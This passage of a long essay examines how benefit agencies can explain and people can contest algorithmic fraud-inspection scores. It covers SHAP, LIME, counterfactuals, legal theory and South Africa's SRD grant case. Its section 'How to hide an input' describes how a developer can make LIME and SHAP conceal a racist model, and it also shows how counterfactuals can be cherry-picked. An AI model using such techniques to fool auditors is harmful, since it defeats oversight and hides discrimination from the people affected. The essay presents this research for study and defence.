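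Disclosure can affect honest people too. One of Cnaf's variables is how often and by how much a claimant has corrected pre-filled income figures downwards. A claimant who learns this may hesitate to correct a figure that is wrong. Secrecy would prevent this only by keeping her unaware that doing so might count against her. It would be fairer for the agency to reconsider the variable.

The invented household would have stayed below the threshold without its recent move, so a family in the same position could more simply avoid inspection by reporting its new address a few months late. The agency therefore has reason to worry about publishing both the formula and the threshold. It could publish the weights but keep the exact threshold secret, or choose some households for inspection at random so that no score rules out an inspection. Cnaf's ranking already has a similar effect, because a claimant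 who knows the weights still can't tell how low her score must be to avoid a check.

Nobody has yet shown how much evasion follows when an agency publishes its weights. Cnaf's decision makes it possible to test this by seeing whether score-based checks find fewer overpayments than before. The results will be hard to interpret, though, because pre-filled declarations are also changing the errors claimants make.

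The objection that disclosure helps people avoid inspection is weakest when an agency tells a household about its own data after the inspection is over. The household can no longer avoid that inspection, and most of what it would learn concerns its own past. It might use the information to avoid the next inspection, but the agency would reveal little by saying it had counted three income changes if it kept the threshold secret and varied how it selected households.

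## What post-hoc methods show about a score

The agency could show the household how its data led to the score by printing the whole calculation, because it has only three inputs. If the model had hundreds of inputs and no readable formula, the agency would need a post-hoc method. Three kinds are in common use: Shapley-value attribution, local surrogate models and counterfactual explanations. The household's formula is a good test case for them because anyone can compare the explanation with the real calculation.

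### Shapley values

SHAP, which the computer scientists Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, is a feature attribution. It takes the gap between one person's score and the average score of a comparison group, and divides that gap among the inputs. The rule for dividing it comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to share out a group's winnings among players who contribute different amounts. The calculation has three steps:

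1. Begin with the comparison group's average score.
2. Reveal the household's inputs one at a time, and record how far each one moves the average.
3. Do this for every possible order of the inputs, and average the movements for each input.

As a formula, the contribution of input j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't include j, and v(S) is the average score when only the inputs in S have the household's values. The sum covers every such set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

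The household's z is a weighted sum, so an input changes it by the same amount whatever order the inputs are added in. An input's contribution is therefore its weight times the difference between the household's value and the group's average, as Thackshanaramana shows in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026). Suppose 20% of all households in the agency's records have three or more income changes, 50% get the housing supplement and 10% have recently moved. The average z for all households is then −3.0 + 0.24 + 0.45 + 0.06, or −2.25.

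| Input | Weight | Group average | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: income changes | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
| B: housing supplement | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| C: recent move | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |

The contributions add up to 1.95, which takes z from −2.25 to the household's −0.3. The supplement has a larger weight than the move, but the move makes a larger contribution because few of the other households have moved, while half of them get the supplement. Both rankings are correct because the weight measures how much z rises when an input changes from 0 to 1, while the contribution measures how far the input sets this household apart from the others.

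The result therefore depends on the comparison group. If the agency compares the household only with others that get the supplement, the group's average for B is 1 and the supplement contributes nothing. The explanation then omits the supplement, even though the household would not have been inspected without it. If the agency instead compares the household with one that has three zeros, the contributions equal the weights, and the supplement ranks second again. An agency that preferred not to discuss the supplement could argue that recipients are the natural comparison group and so leave it out while keeping the arithmetic correct.

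Someone also has to decide how the software fills in the inputs it hasn't revealed yet. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways. The interventional version averages over the whole group. The observational version averages only over members who share the values revealed so far, which matters when inputs tend to occur together. Suppose that 15% of households with the supplement have recently moved, compared with 5% of those without it, and that income changes are unrelated to either. The observational version then gives the supplement 0.35 and the move 0.64, instead of 0.45 and 0.54. A household that has moved is more likely to get the supplement, so when the move comes first in the order, it is credited with part of the supplement's contribution. *GRANITE* (2026), which presents a method for finding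 cases where attributions agree, traces disagreements partly to this choice, and its example confirms that they can arise even for an input whose effect the model just adds to the score.

### Local surrogate models

LIME, which dates from 2016, builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases similar to the person's own. The procedure is as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the person's record.
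2. Run the original model on each copy.
3. Give each copy more weight the closer it is to the real record.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that comes as close as possible to the model's outputs on those copies.
5. Report the weights of the simple formula as the explanation.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the fourth step as a search for the simple formula g that minimises

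Σ π(x′) × [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is its closeness to the real record, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs that g uses.

Three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight records. If g can include all three inputs and the agency uses LIME to explain z, LIME returns the weights 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, because z is already a weighted sum. LIME therefore ranks the supplement above the move, while SHAP ranks the move higher when its comparison group is the whole population.

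If the agency uses LIME to explain the probability p instead, no weighted sum fits perfectly, because the logistic function is a curve. Counting all eight records equally, LIME attributes 17 percentage points to the income changes, 13 to the supplement and 8 to the move. The simple formula gives the household a probability of 0.38, whereas the agency's model gives 0.43. If LIME counts only the household's own record and the three that differ from it in one input, the figures become 24, 19 and 14 points, and the simple formula gives exactly 0.43. But a surrogate that fits one case well can be useless for others nearby. This formula would give a household with three zeros a probability of about −0.15, which is impossible.

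### Counterfactuals

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had disputed that the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. In 2017, they and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations. To find one, the software tries altered versions of the record, keeps those that change the result, and returns the one closest to the original. For the household, it looks for the record x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) while keeping p(x′) at or below 0.35.

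The household's z is only about 0.32 above the threshold, and each of the three weights is larger than that. Removing any one input would therefore have prevented the inspection (p would have been about 0.18 without A, 0.23 without B and 0.29 without C), so three different counterfactuals are true.

All three statements involve one change, so counting changes can't determine which is closest. The software will pick the move if "closest" means the smallest shift in the score, and the income changes if the agency prefers whatever takes the household furthest below the threshold. Whoever explains the score therefore also chooses which questions the household is likely to ask. A household that hears about income changes may go through its payslips and find the employer's correction. If it hears about the supplement, it may ask whether the agency is singling out people on low incomes or from an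 ethnic minority.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system actually did. The household can test it by redoing the sum. An explanation that cited the household's nationality would fail, since nationality isn't in the formula. The LIME formula that gives the household 0.38 is less faithful to its result than the one that gives 0.43. But SHAP explanations are faithful with any of the comparison groups, and so are all three counterfactuals. Testing for faithfulness can therefore rule out false explanations, but it can't determine which true one the agency should send.

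A faithful explanation can also reveal very little. Günther and colleagues therefore ask whether an explanation is informative. They compare all the models that would give a person her score with the subset that would also give her the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the subset is less complex than the full set. They measure a set's complexity by how well its models could fit random noise.

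SHAP is very informative for the household, because anyone who knows that z is a weighted sum and knows the group averages can calculate the weights from the contributions. For example, dividing the supplement's contribution of 0.45 by 0.5 gives its weight of 0.9. The weights, the averages and the baseline of −2.25 then give the whole formula. If the model were a large neural network, the same three contributions could come from many different models that score the household's neighbours quite differently.

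Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unrestricted depth, and that counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions in general. Both become informative with extra guarantees, for instance that the trees are shallow or that the score can't change abruptly. A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds for a whole region of similar cases. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that these methods could satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act without such guarantees.

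The proofs do not fully support that legal conclusion. They concern what an explanation reveals about the model, while the household mainly wants to know about its own case. If it learns that it would not have been inspected with two income changes instead of three, it can use that fact even if the fact implies nothing about anyone else. The proofs are a more serious problem for an auditor, who wants to infer from a few explanations how the model treats everybody.

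### When explanations disagree

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four explanation methods to one person's result from one model. The model, a gradient-boosted tree, predicted income from 12 facts about each person by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. One version of SHAP gave the first fact a large share of the result, while DiCE, a counterfactual-based method, rated the ninth fact highest. The paper argues that studying the model more closely would not show which method is right, because a complicated model has no unique true reason for its result.

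Later work explains many disagreements between methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. It notes that methods often compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. In the household's case, for example, LIME reports the effect of changing an input, while SHAP reports the distance from an average. The paper recommends comparing methods only when they explain the same output with the same baseline and the same treatment of missing inputs. This is good advice for researchers, but it helps the household only if the agency identifies the comparison group in its letter.

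How the agency records its data can also affect the explanation. The household's A is a yes-or-no version of a count of income changes, and converting numbers into ranges like this is common. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that such conversions can substantially change SHAP's results even when the trained model stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) repeated the comparison and added LIME. Putting a number into ranges changed the predicted class in only 0.8–5.8% of cases, but it materially changed the SHAP attribution in a large majority of them. The ranking of the inputs barely changed. With LIME, running the software again changed the ranking more than the conversion did, because LIME draws its altered copies at random. A ranked list is therefore more reliable to send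 people than exact contributions, and the agency should keep the output it sent instead of generating a new one if somebody complains.

The choice of model affects the reasons too. Thackshanaramana trained four models based on decision trees and one logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. He then compared the SHAP rankings for each pair of models in cases where all five gave the same answer. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the correlation between the rankings was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In data from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, both types of model rated some defendants as high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions in a tree-based model and age in the logistic regression.

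The explanations could still be right, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. One of the study's controls is weaker than it looks. Retraining a tree-based model with a different random seed produced rankings with a correlation of exactly 1.000, which suggests that the seed changed nothing and that the study was comparing a model with itself. The main finding, which doesn't depend on that control, implies that the household would learn from an explanation why this model selected it, but that an agency that had bought another product could have reached the same result and given different reasons.

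Thackshanaramana proposes checking how well several models agree on the reasons in each case, and sending the case to a human if the average correlation is below 0.5. When agreement among four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. Low agreement is a reason to ask why the agency chose its model, but it isn't a good reason to withhold the explanation, because the household has a right to know what that model did.

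### How to hide an input

Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 that a dishonest developer could make LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations for a racist model. Both methods work by running the model on altered records, and these often look unlike the records of real people. The developer can exploit the difference in three steps:

1. Build a biased model. For the COMPAS data, which covered 6,172 defendants in Florida, the researchers used one that rated every African American defendant as high-risk and nobody else.
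2. Train a second program to tell real records from altered ones.
3. Combine them, so that real people get the biased result while altered records get a result that depends only on an irrelevant input.

The combined model still discriminated against real defendants. But LIME and SHAP got most of their information from the altered records, and the researchers report that race no longer stood out as an important input.

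The trick would be hard to use on the household's formula, because an altered copy of a record with three yes-or-no inputs looks like another real household's record. It becomes easier as the number of inputs grows and more of the altered records describe people who couldn't exist, such as a pensioner aged 12.

Researchers have since made some progress in detecting the trick. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated it and tested AXE, a measure of explanation quality, which always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. However, this test concerned a known attack. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that developers can still disguise an unfair model, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and doesn't inspect the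 model itself.

An agency can mislead people without any such software by picking a convenient explanation. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a bank that rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The bank's stated policy is to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, which here would be an income of €28,000 and being a man. To avoid mentioning gender, the bank could announce a different measure of closeness after seeing the options. Under a standard measure of distance, the best counterfactual becomes an income of €26,000, a permanent job and being a year older, which the bank could report without saying anything false.

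The researchers also found that an outside auditor usually couldn't catch this kind of selection, even with full access to the procedure, because ordinary variation between valid counterfactuals was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking. They recommend fixing the procedure in advance and making it reproducible. In the household's case, the agency could go further and list every single change that would have prevented the inspection, which takes only three sentences. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the list would be too long, so the agency would need to publish a rule for shortening it.

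Bordt and colleagues think these problems make post-hoc explanations unsuitable wherever the two sides have opposing interests. A hospital and a software company that are trying to improve a diagnosis both want the most revealing explanation, whereas a bank that expects a customer to challenge a refusal does not. A benefits agency falls between these cases. It has a legal duty to get payments right and gains nothing from wrongly suspending one, but its officials may want to avoid complaints, extra work and public criticism of the model. A court would be wise to treat the agency's choice of explanation like any other evidence from a party to the dispute.

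### The case for a readable model

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called on organisations to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black-box models with post-hoc explanations. She argued that an explanation can't match a black box in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some people, and they have no way of knowing that it is. She also denied that interpretable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, the kind of data benefits agencies hold.

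Thackshanaramana's figures give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. Across his 24 datasets, logistic regression was right 79.2% of the time on average and the best tree-based model 82.7%, a difference of 35 errors per 1,000 cases. This is an imperfect test of Rudin's claim because all the models ran with default settings, some of the data had nothing to do with people, and other interpretable models may do better than logistic regression. The gap still matters, since some of those errors would be needless inspections. An agency should have to measure the difference on its own files before it gives up a formula that people can read. France's family-benefits office chose logistic regression for its readability, so using a readable model is practical even for a system that covers millions of households.

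One objection is that people may not understand even a readable formula. Few French claimants could work out their own score from the two published formulas. Publishing the weights doesn't show how much non-experts understand, which is an empirical question.

A readable formula can also be unjustified, as the supplement's weight of 0.9 may be. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, point out that the law requires reasons partly because officials decide more carefully when they know they must defend the result, and that software can't feel this pressure. But the officials who choose the inputs and the threshold can feel it, particularly if the public will be able to read the formula. They also warn, and this is harder to answer, that explanations are good at making authority seem legitimate, so a clear account of a bad rule may persuade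 people to accept it.

Even with a readable model, the agency still has to choose which explanation to give. The household's formula is fully readable, yet it produced several rankings and three counterfactuals. But with a readable model, the household, or anyone helping it, can recalculate the score and find the reasons that the agency left out. With a secret black box, they would have to rely on the agency's account.

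### What legal experts thought

Some researchers have tried to specify what the law requires of these methods. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, derive requirements for explanations from European law. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) turns the AI Act's requirements into criteria for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and ranks methods by them. Such a ranking can help an agency choose between SHAP and LIME, but it doesn't show the agency which comparison group to use.

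In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed lawyers finished explanations. They contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts played the legal adviser to a bank that had rejected loan applicants using a random forest, a black-box model made of many decision trees. Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole and two of three case-level explanations: a SHAP chart for the applicant, a table of counterfactuals from DiCE, and rules from LORE, such as the conditions that led to a refusal and those that would have led to approval. The researchers designed the scenario assuming that the explanations were true to the model.

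The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They liked the system-level chart least, because it contained nothing about the applicant. One expert wrote that they "would need additional training to understand and interpret the explanation". Most thought the counterfactuals were too unclear for an average customer, although they valued seeing which facts had mattered. Only four people judged LORE, and their opinions ranged from hardly helpful to fairly intelligible.

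A small majority of the experts thought that DiCE's counterfactuals would help an applicant contest a refusal, and they were evenly divided on the SHAP chart. They considered both inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One remarked that a counterfactual might please a customer by showing her how to improve her chances next time, but would not help her assess whether she had suffered discrimination. The experts' views were almost the same whether the model had been right or wrong to reject the applicant.

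The study had too few participants to establish what lawyers in general think, and some of the complaints were about unlabelled or confusing charts that a better designer could fix. Several experts asked for plain text alongside the pictures, with more detail for readers who wanted it. State and colleagues expect that lay people may need similar help with interpretable models. But better presentation would not satisfy the two interviewees who argued most strongly that an explanation of how the model reached its result must come with a justification. SHAP, DiCE and LORE have no information about the law, so a person has to supply the justification.

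The experts' modest confidence in counterfactuals as a basis for an appeal may also be too high. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that counterfactuals and LIME can at most show that a model makes a mistake somewhere among similar cases, which is not by itself a reason to overturn the decision about this person.

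## What a person needs in order to contest a score

To overturn its selection for inspection, the household would have to persuade somebody that the agency had made a mistake. Lawyers and philosophers often defend the right to an explanation by pointing to this need:

1. People have a right to contest decisions that seriously affect them.
2. Someone who contests a decision needs grounds for thinking it is wrong.
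3. An explanation supplies those grounds.
4. The decision-maker therefore owes the person an explanation.

The CJEU reasoned similarly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In 2022 the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gave the right a moral basis, which she calls informed self-advocacy. She argues that people should be able to stand up for their own interests when they deal with institutions that have power over them. According to Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), she regards the ability to contest decisions as central to self-advocacy. Her account also covers planning, because people need to understand society's rules to reach their goals. Some critics answer that such a right would hold software to a higher standard of openness than traditional decision-making. Others, including Grote in earlier work, doubt that laypeople have the statistical knowledge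 to use the information.

The first premise is fairly sound when an agency cuts a benefit, because claimants can usually appeal. It is weaker for an inspection, which may not count as a decision. The second premise depends on the appeal procedure, since an appeal body that examines the whole case again might find the mistake on its own. But the claimant still has to judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble, and she can hardly do that without some idea of what went wrong. Most of the recent criticism concerns the third premise.

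### Recourse and contestation

Someone who contests a decision wants the decision-maker to reverse it because it was wrong, while someone who seeks recourse treats the decision as correct and changes her circumstances to get a different result next time. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview. She can now look for an internship, but this information doesn't help her show that the employer treated her unfairly.

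Recourse and contestation usually call for different counterfactuals. Recourse depends on facts a person can change, while contestation often depends on facts she can't, such as her age or race. "If you were three years younger, you would have had an interview" is useless as advice but valuable as evidence of age discrimination. Recourse also assumes that the person and the decision-maker are cooperating, whereas in a dispute the decision-maker may prefer that she never finds the error.

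Recourse makes little sense for the household. The agency could advise it to keep a steadier income, give up its housing supplement or stay at one address, but the agency has no good reason to want any of these changes. Such advice could also do harm by leading the household to try to steady its income when the real problem was that the agency had counted the same income change twice.

### What it means for a decision to be wrong

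Freiesleben and colleagues define contestation by comparing the actual decision with two standards. In the household's case, let Y be 1 if the file contains an incorrect payment and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody knows Y when the agency chooses whom to inspect. With 1 meaning "inspect" and 0 meaning "don't inspect", the definitions are:

- Normatively correct decision: d* = Y. The agency inspects exactly those files that contain an incorrect payment.
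- Epistemically correct decision: d(x) = 1 if P(Y = 1 | x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x is the household's true data, P is the true probability for households with such data, and τ is the threshold, 0.35.
- Actual decision: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p̂ is the agency's model and x̃ is the data in its records, either of which may be wrong.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from d*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x). "Normative" here refers to the agency's own aims, which need not be morally right, so the household can hold the agency to standards the agency already accepts. This is useful because people settle most such disputes by negotiation rather than in court.

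If 0.43 is the true probability that the household's file contains a mistake, inspecting every household with this score is correct given what the agency knows. But about 57 of every 100 such households have files with no mistake, and they can dispute whether they should be inspected. The agency accepted these unnecessary inspections when it set its threshold. A household can't easily prove beforehand that its file has no mistakes, since that is what the inspection is meant to establish. It has a better chance of showing that the agency used the wrong data or a poor estimate.

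The balance changes if the agency suspends payments at the same threshold, because those 57 households would then lose money although nothing was wrong. They could reasonably argue that 0.35 is too low for a suspension. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people may challenge a threshold in this way, but they restrict their analysis to errors in the data and the estimates.

### When an explanation looks absurd

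Many scholars expect a person to find grounds for contesting a score by comparing its explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on data about 1,000 German loan applicants. They trained a decision tree with no limit on its depth, and it rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, also showed that asking for more money improved this applicant's chances.

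If two nearly identical applicants should get the same answer but only one is accepted, the model must be wrong about one of them. The mistake may be the acceptance, in which case both should be rejected, so the difference alone is not enough to overturn the rejection.

The paper demonstrates this with a hypothetical lender. Each applicant has a number x between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of repaying, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, so the lender correctly refuses her. A counterfactual would show her that the lender would have approved her at 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. She has found a real error, but it is that the lender would approve someone with a 26% chance of repaying, not that it refused her.

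LIME can reveal even less. Near an applicant with x = 0.6, the model's estimate of the chance of repayment falls as x rises, although the true chance goes up. The applicant can show that the estimates are wrong, but approving her is correct whether her chance of repayment is the model's 0.8 or the true 0.6. The decisions for all applicants whose x is within 0.1 of hers are also correct.

Anchors, a method from the inventors of LIME, looks for a few conditions that, among similar cases, are nearly always enough to produce the result. For the household, the anchor would be all three facts together, because no two of them are enough to trigger an inspection. A person can compare an anchor with her own view of what ought to be enough. In the German data, a smaller decision tree refused applicants who had certain kinds of bank account and wanted to borrow for more than 31 months. The researchers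 compared this with a rule that good savings should be enough for approval, even when the loan is long. Ten people in the training data fell under both rules. If the savings rule is right, the model is wrong about those ten, but not necessarily about the person who received the explanation.

All three results depend on common sense being right, and it often isn't. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, because only the adult can sign a binding contract. People with very high earnings can have irregular income from self-employment, and so a higher risk of default. Any threshold also separates people who are almost alike. A household with three income changes could complain that it barely differs from one with two, but people just on the wrong side of almost any other limit could make the same complaint.

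### Wrong data

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three other kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The easiest for the household to use is proof that its data are wrong. If one of the three income changes was a duplicate entry for a corrected payslip, A should be 0 and p about 0.18. To defend the inspection, the agency would then have to doubt its own model.

Some errors don't change the score, though. If the agency had recorded five income changes and one was a duplicate, A would still be 1. The household would be entitled to have its record corrected, but the correction would not be a ground for cancelling the inspection. So the household needs both its data and a way to find out what score the correct data would produce. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend "what-if" access, which lets people run a limited number of alternative inputs through the model. If the agency prints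 the formula, the household can do the same with a calculator.

Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in the records behind a decision. In their example, a bank rejects a mortgage applicant because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. They conclude that the bank should simply ask her to confirm what it has on file.

### Facts the model leaves out

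A person may also have evidence that the model has no data on. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce her drafts and handwritten notes. Similarly, another office might have checked all the household's payslips for the same year a month earlier and found them correct. The three inputs would still be accurate and the formula would still give 0.43, but someone who knew about the earlier check would estimate a much lower chance of an incorrect payment.

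Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with the principle of total evidence, a rule in the philosophy of science that people should use all the evidence they have. They also prove that an ideal model with extra facts makes, on average, at most as many normatively wrong decisions as an ideal model without them.

The proof is less reassuring for a benefits office, because an official doesn't weigh evidence as an ideal model would. She may give too much weight to a moving story or believe an articulate claimant more readily than a hesitant one. The agency also has no formula for weighing the new fact, so the household has to explain why it matters. These problems are reasons to record how officials treat such evidence, but they are weak reasons to refuse it, especially when the model is wrong about as often as it is here.

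### Equally good models that disagree

The third kind of evidence concerns the model itself. Developers make many choices when they build a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random seed that starts the training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different predictions for some individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. This could affect the household because its score is only slightly above the threshold. If an equally accurate version of the formula had weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, z would be −0.7 and p about 0.33, and the agency would not inspect.

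Suppose the agency builds ten equally good versions, of which six select the household and four don't. If inspecting is the epistemically correct decision, four versions are wrong. If it isn't, six are wrong. A version chosen at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this household. In general, the chance of error is at least

θ = min(share of models that select the person, share that don't)

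This assumes that the data are right and that the agency has no good reason to prefer the version it used.

Freiesleben and colleagues want decision-makers to tell people this figure, but it is a weaker ground for reversal than the other two. θ is the smaller of two shares, so it can't exceed one half and never shows that a decision is more likely wrong than right. If eight of the ten versions would not have selected the household, the agency would struggle to defend its choice. If the versions split six to four in favour of selection, the household has good reason to ask an official to look at its file, but little reason to demand that the agency cancel the inspection.

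According to Freiesleben and colleagues, people arguably already have rights to all this evidence under the GDPR. The right to express one's point of view would cover the extra facts, and a broad reading of the right to an explanation would cover what-if access and the disagreement between models. No judgment discussed so far reads the GDPR this broadly. Decision-makers could object that building several models is expensive and that what-if access might expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest is effectively meaningless without such evidence, and that a body that can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

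### Getting a review and winning it

Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals more useful, mainly because they hold them to a lower standard. They distinguish information that is enough to start a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision, and their definition of contestability requires only the first. By that standard, the German applicant whom the model would have accepted for a slightly larger loan has reasonable grounds for a review. A bank ought to reconsider a decision that depends on such a small and strange difference, though that evidence alone doesn't justify granting the loan.

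Huang and Grote also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out. A decision can be epistemically correct and still unlawful. If people of one ethnic origin really did have more incorrect payments on average, a model that used ethnic origin might predict well, and none of the three kinds of evidence would expose the problem. A counterfactual could, by showing that a person of another origin with the same record would have had a different result. Huang and Grote think this counterfactual should count even if a smaller change to something else would also have changed the result. For example, an employer might truthfully tell a rejected applicant that he needed one more year of experience, although it would also have hired him without that year if he were white.

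It is hard to ensure that people receive the counterfactuals they need, because a model might give a woman who is not white the same score if she were white or if she were a man, but a different score if she were a white man. The decision-maker would therefore have to test every combination of the suspect facts. For n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 7 for three facts and 1,023 for ten.

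Some counterfactuals are also useful only to people with the right background knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts that a vegan has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that his diet is the reason. This pattern generally makes sense because vegans tend to get less iron. But this man has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him only if he can connect these facts. His diagnosis, which the model left out, would then change the prediction.

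Huang and Grote propose that people choose their own questions and put several to the model. This is close to what-if access, and it makes it harder for the decision-maker to pick convenient answers. The number of questions would need a limit, because someone who can ask indefinitely may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private data. They also take up Vredenburgh's suggestion of case workers, who would help people decide what to ask. This would cost more than an automatic letter, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable.

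### The South African relief grant

Both papers assume that somebody will consider the evidence once a person has it. The appeal rules for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant prevented this. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 without enough to live on. It pays R370 a month (about US$23). New regulations in April 2022 required people to apply online. Software compared applicants' details with records from the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund and other bodies, and banks reported how much money had come into applicants' accounts. If the two checks disagreed, the bank's result was decisive.

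The bank check treated any deposit as income, as Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains. A deposit might have been a loan or money the applicant had received for someone else. Between March and April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to about 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, according to the North Gauteng High Court's *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The checks can't account for the whole fall, because the new regulations also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 a month. A settlement later raised the limit to R624.

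The government databases also had problems. The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, which together brought the case, cited a 2021 research report that estimated a false rejection rate of 35%, partly because the unemployment data were one to two years old. At a later hearing they argued that the databases had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed, as Roberts (2026) reported in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. All of these figures come from the challengers rather than from court findings.

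An applicant who appealed could not submit new evidence. If a woman's brother sent her R700 to buy medicine for their mother, the agency could have told her, "You received R700 last month, and the limit is R624." That explanation would have been true, included all the data that mattered to the decision, and shown her exactly what to dispute. But she could not have submitted her brother's message explaining the payment. The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable test available for such a large scheme, and argued that appeals would reduce the number of wrongful rejections. An appeal body can't correct many wrongful rejections if it sees only the information that led to them.

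In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government had conceded during the case that appeals did not allow further evidence. Judge Leonard Twala called the appeal procedure too narrow and wrote that it should be a complete rehearing. Fasken's *breaking barriers high court declares srd grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that the ruling requires the government to let rejected applicants present new evidence. The court also ordered the government to accept applications in person.

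The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the judges questioned whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones or internet access, and the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, *South Africa*, 2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026), so the High Court's conclusions may not stand. About eight million people receive the grant.

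### Where to take a challenge, and with whom

The woman with the R700 deposit could dispute her own rejection, whereas the IEJ and #PayTheGrants challenged the rules that applied to everyone. Schmude and colleagues found the same contrast between individual and collective challenges when they interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design. The experts sorted 40 cards that described ways to explain or challenge a decision. They also discussed a fictional claimant whom the French family-benefits algorithm had flagged for fraud.

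The researchers also distinguished judicial channels from non-judicial ones, such as mediation, an ombudsman or a direct request to an official. Most of the experts knew the judicial channels well and the others poorly, though one remarked that most of the life of the law takes place outside the courts. Their limited knowledge of non-judicial channels is worrying because a duplicate entry calls for a quick correction by someone at the agency, and few households would go to court over an inspection.

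The experts said explanations and challenges would achieve little if a public body had built the system to impose sanctions, selected vulnerable people disproportionately, or hid or failed to provide non-judicial channels. Some experts also feared that an agency that did everything properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation", or that people would challenge acceptable decisions just to delay them. Schmude and colleagues recruited the experts from European universities and public institutions, partly through their own contacts, so their findings reflect how specialists think about these channels. Claimants might have described different obstacles.

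An individual challenge can correct the household's file, but it doesn't change the weight on the housing supplement. The experts thought collective action was a better way to dispute patterns that affect many people, though they saw it as underdeveloped in EU law. Collective action is also slow. The South African groups went to court in July 2023, and more than three years later the appeal is undecided.

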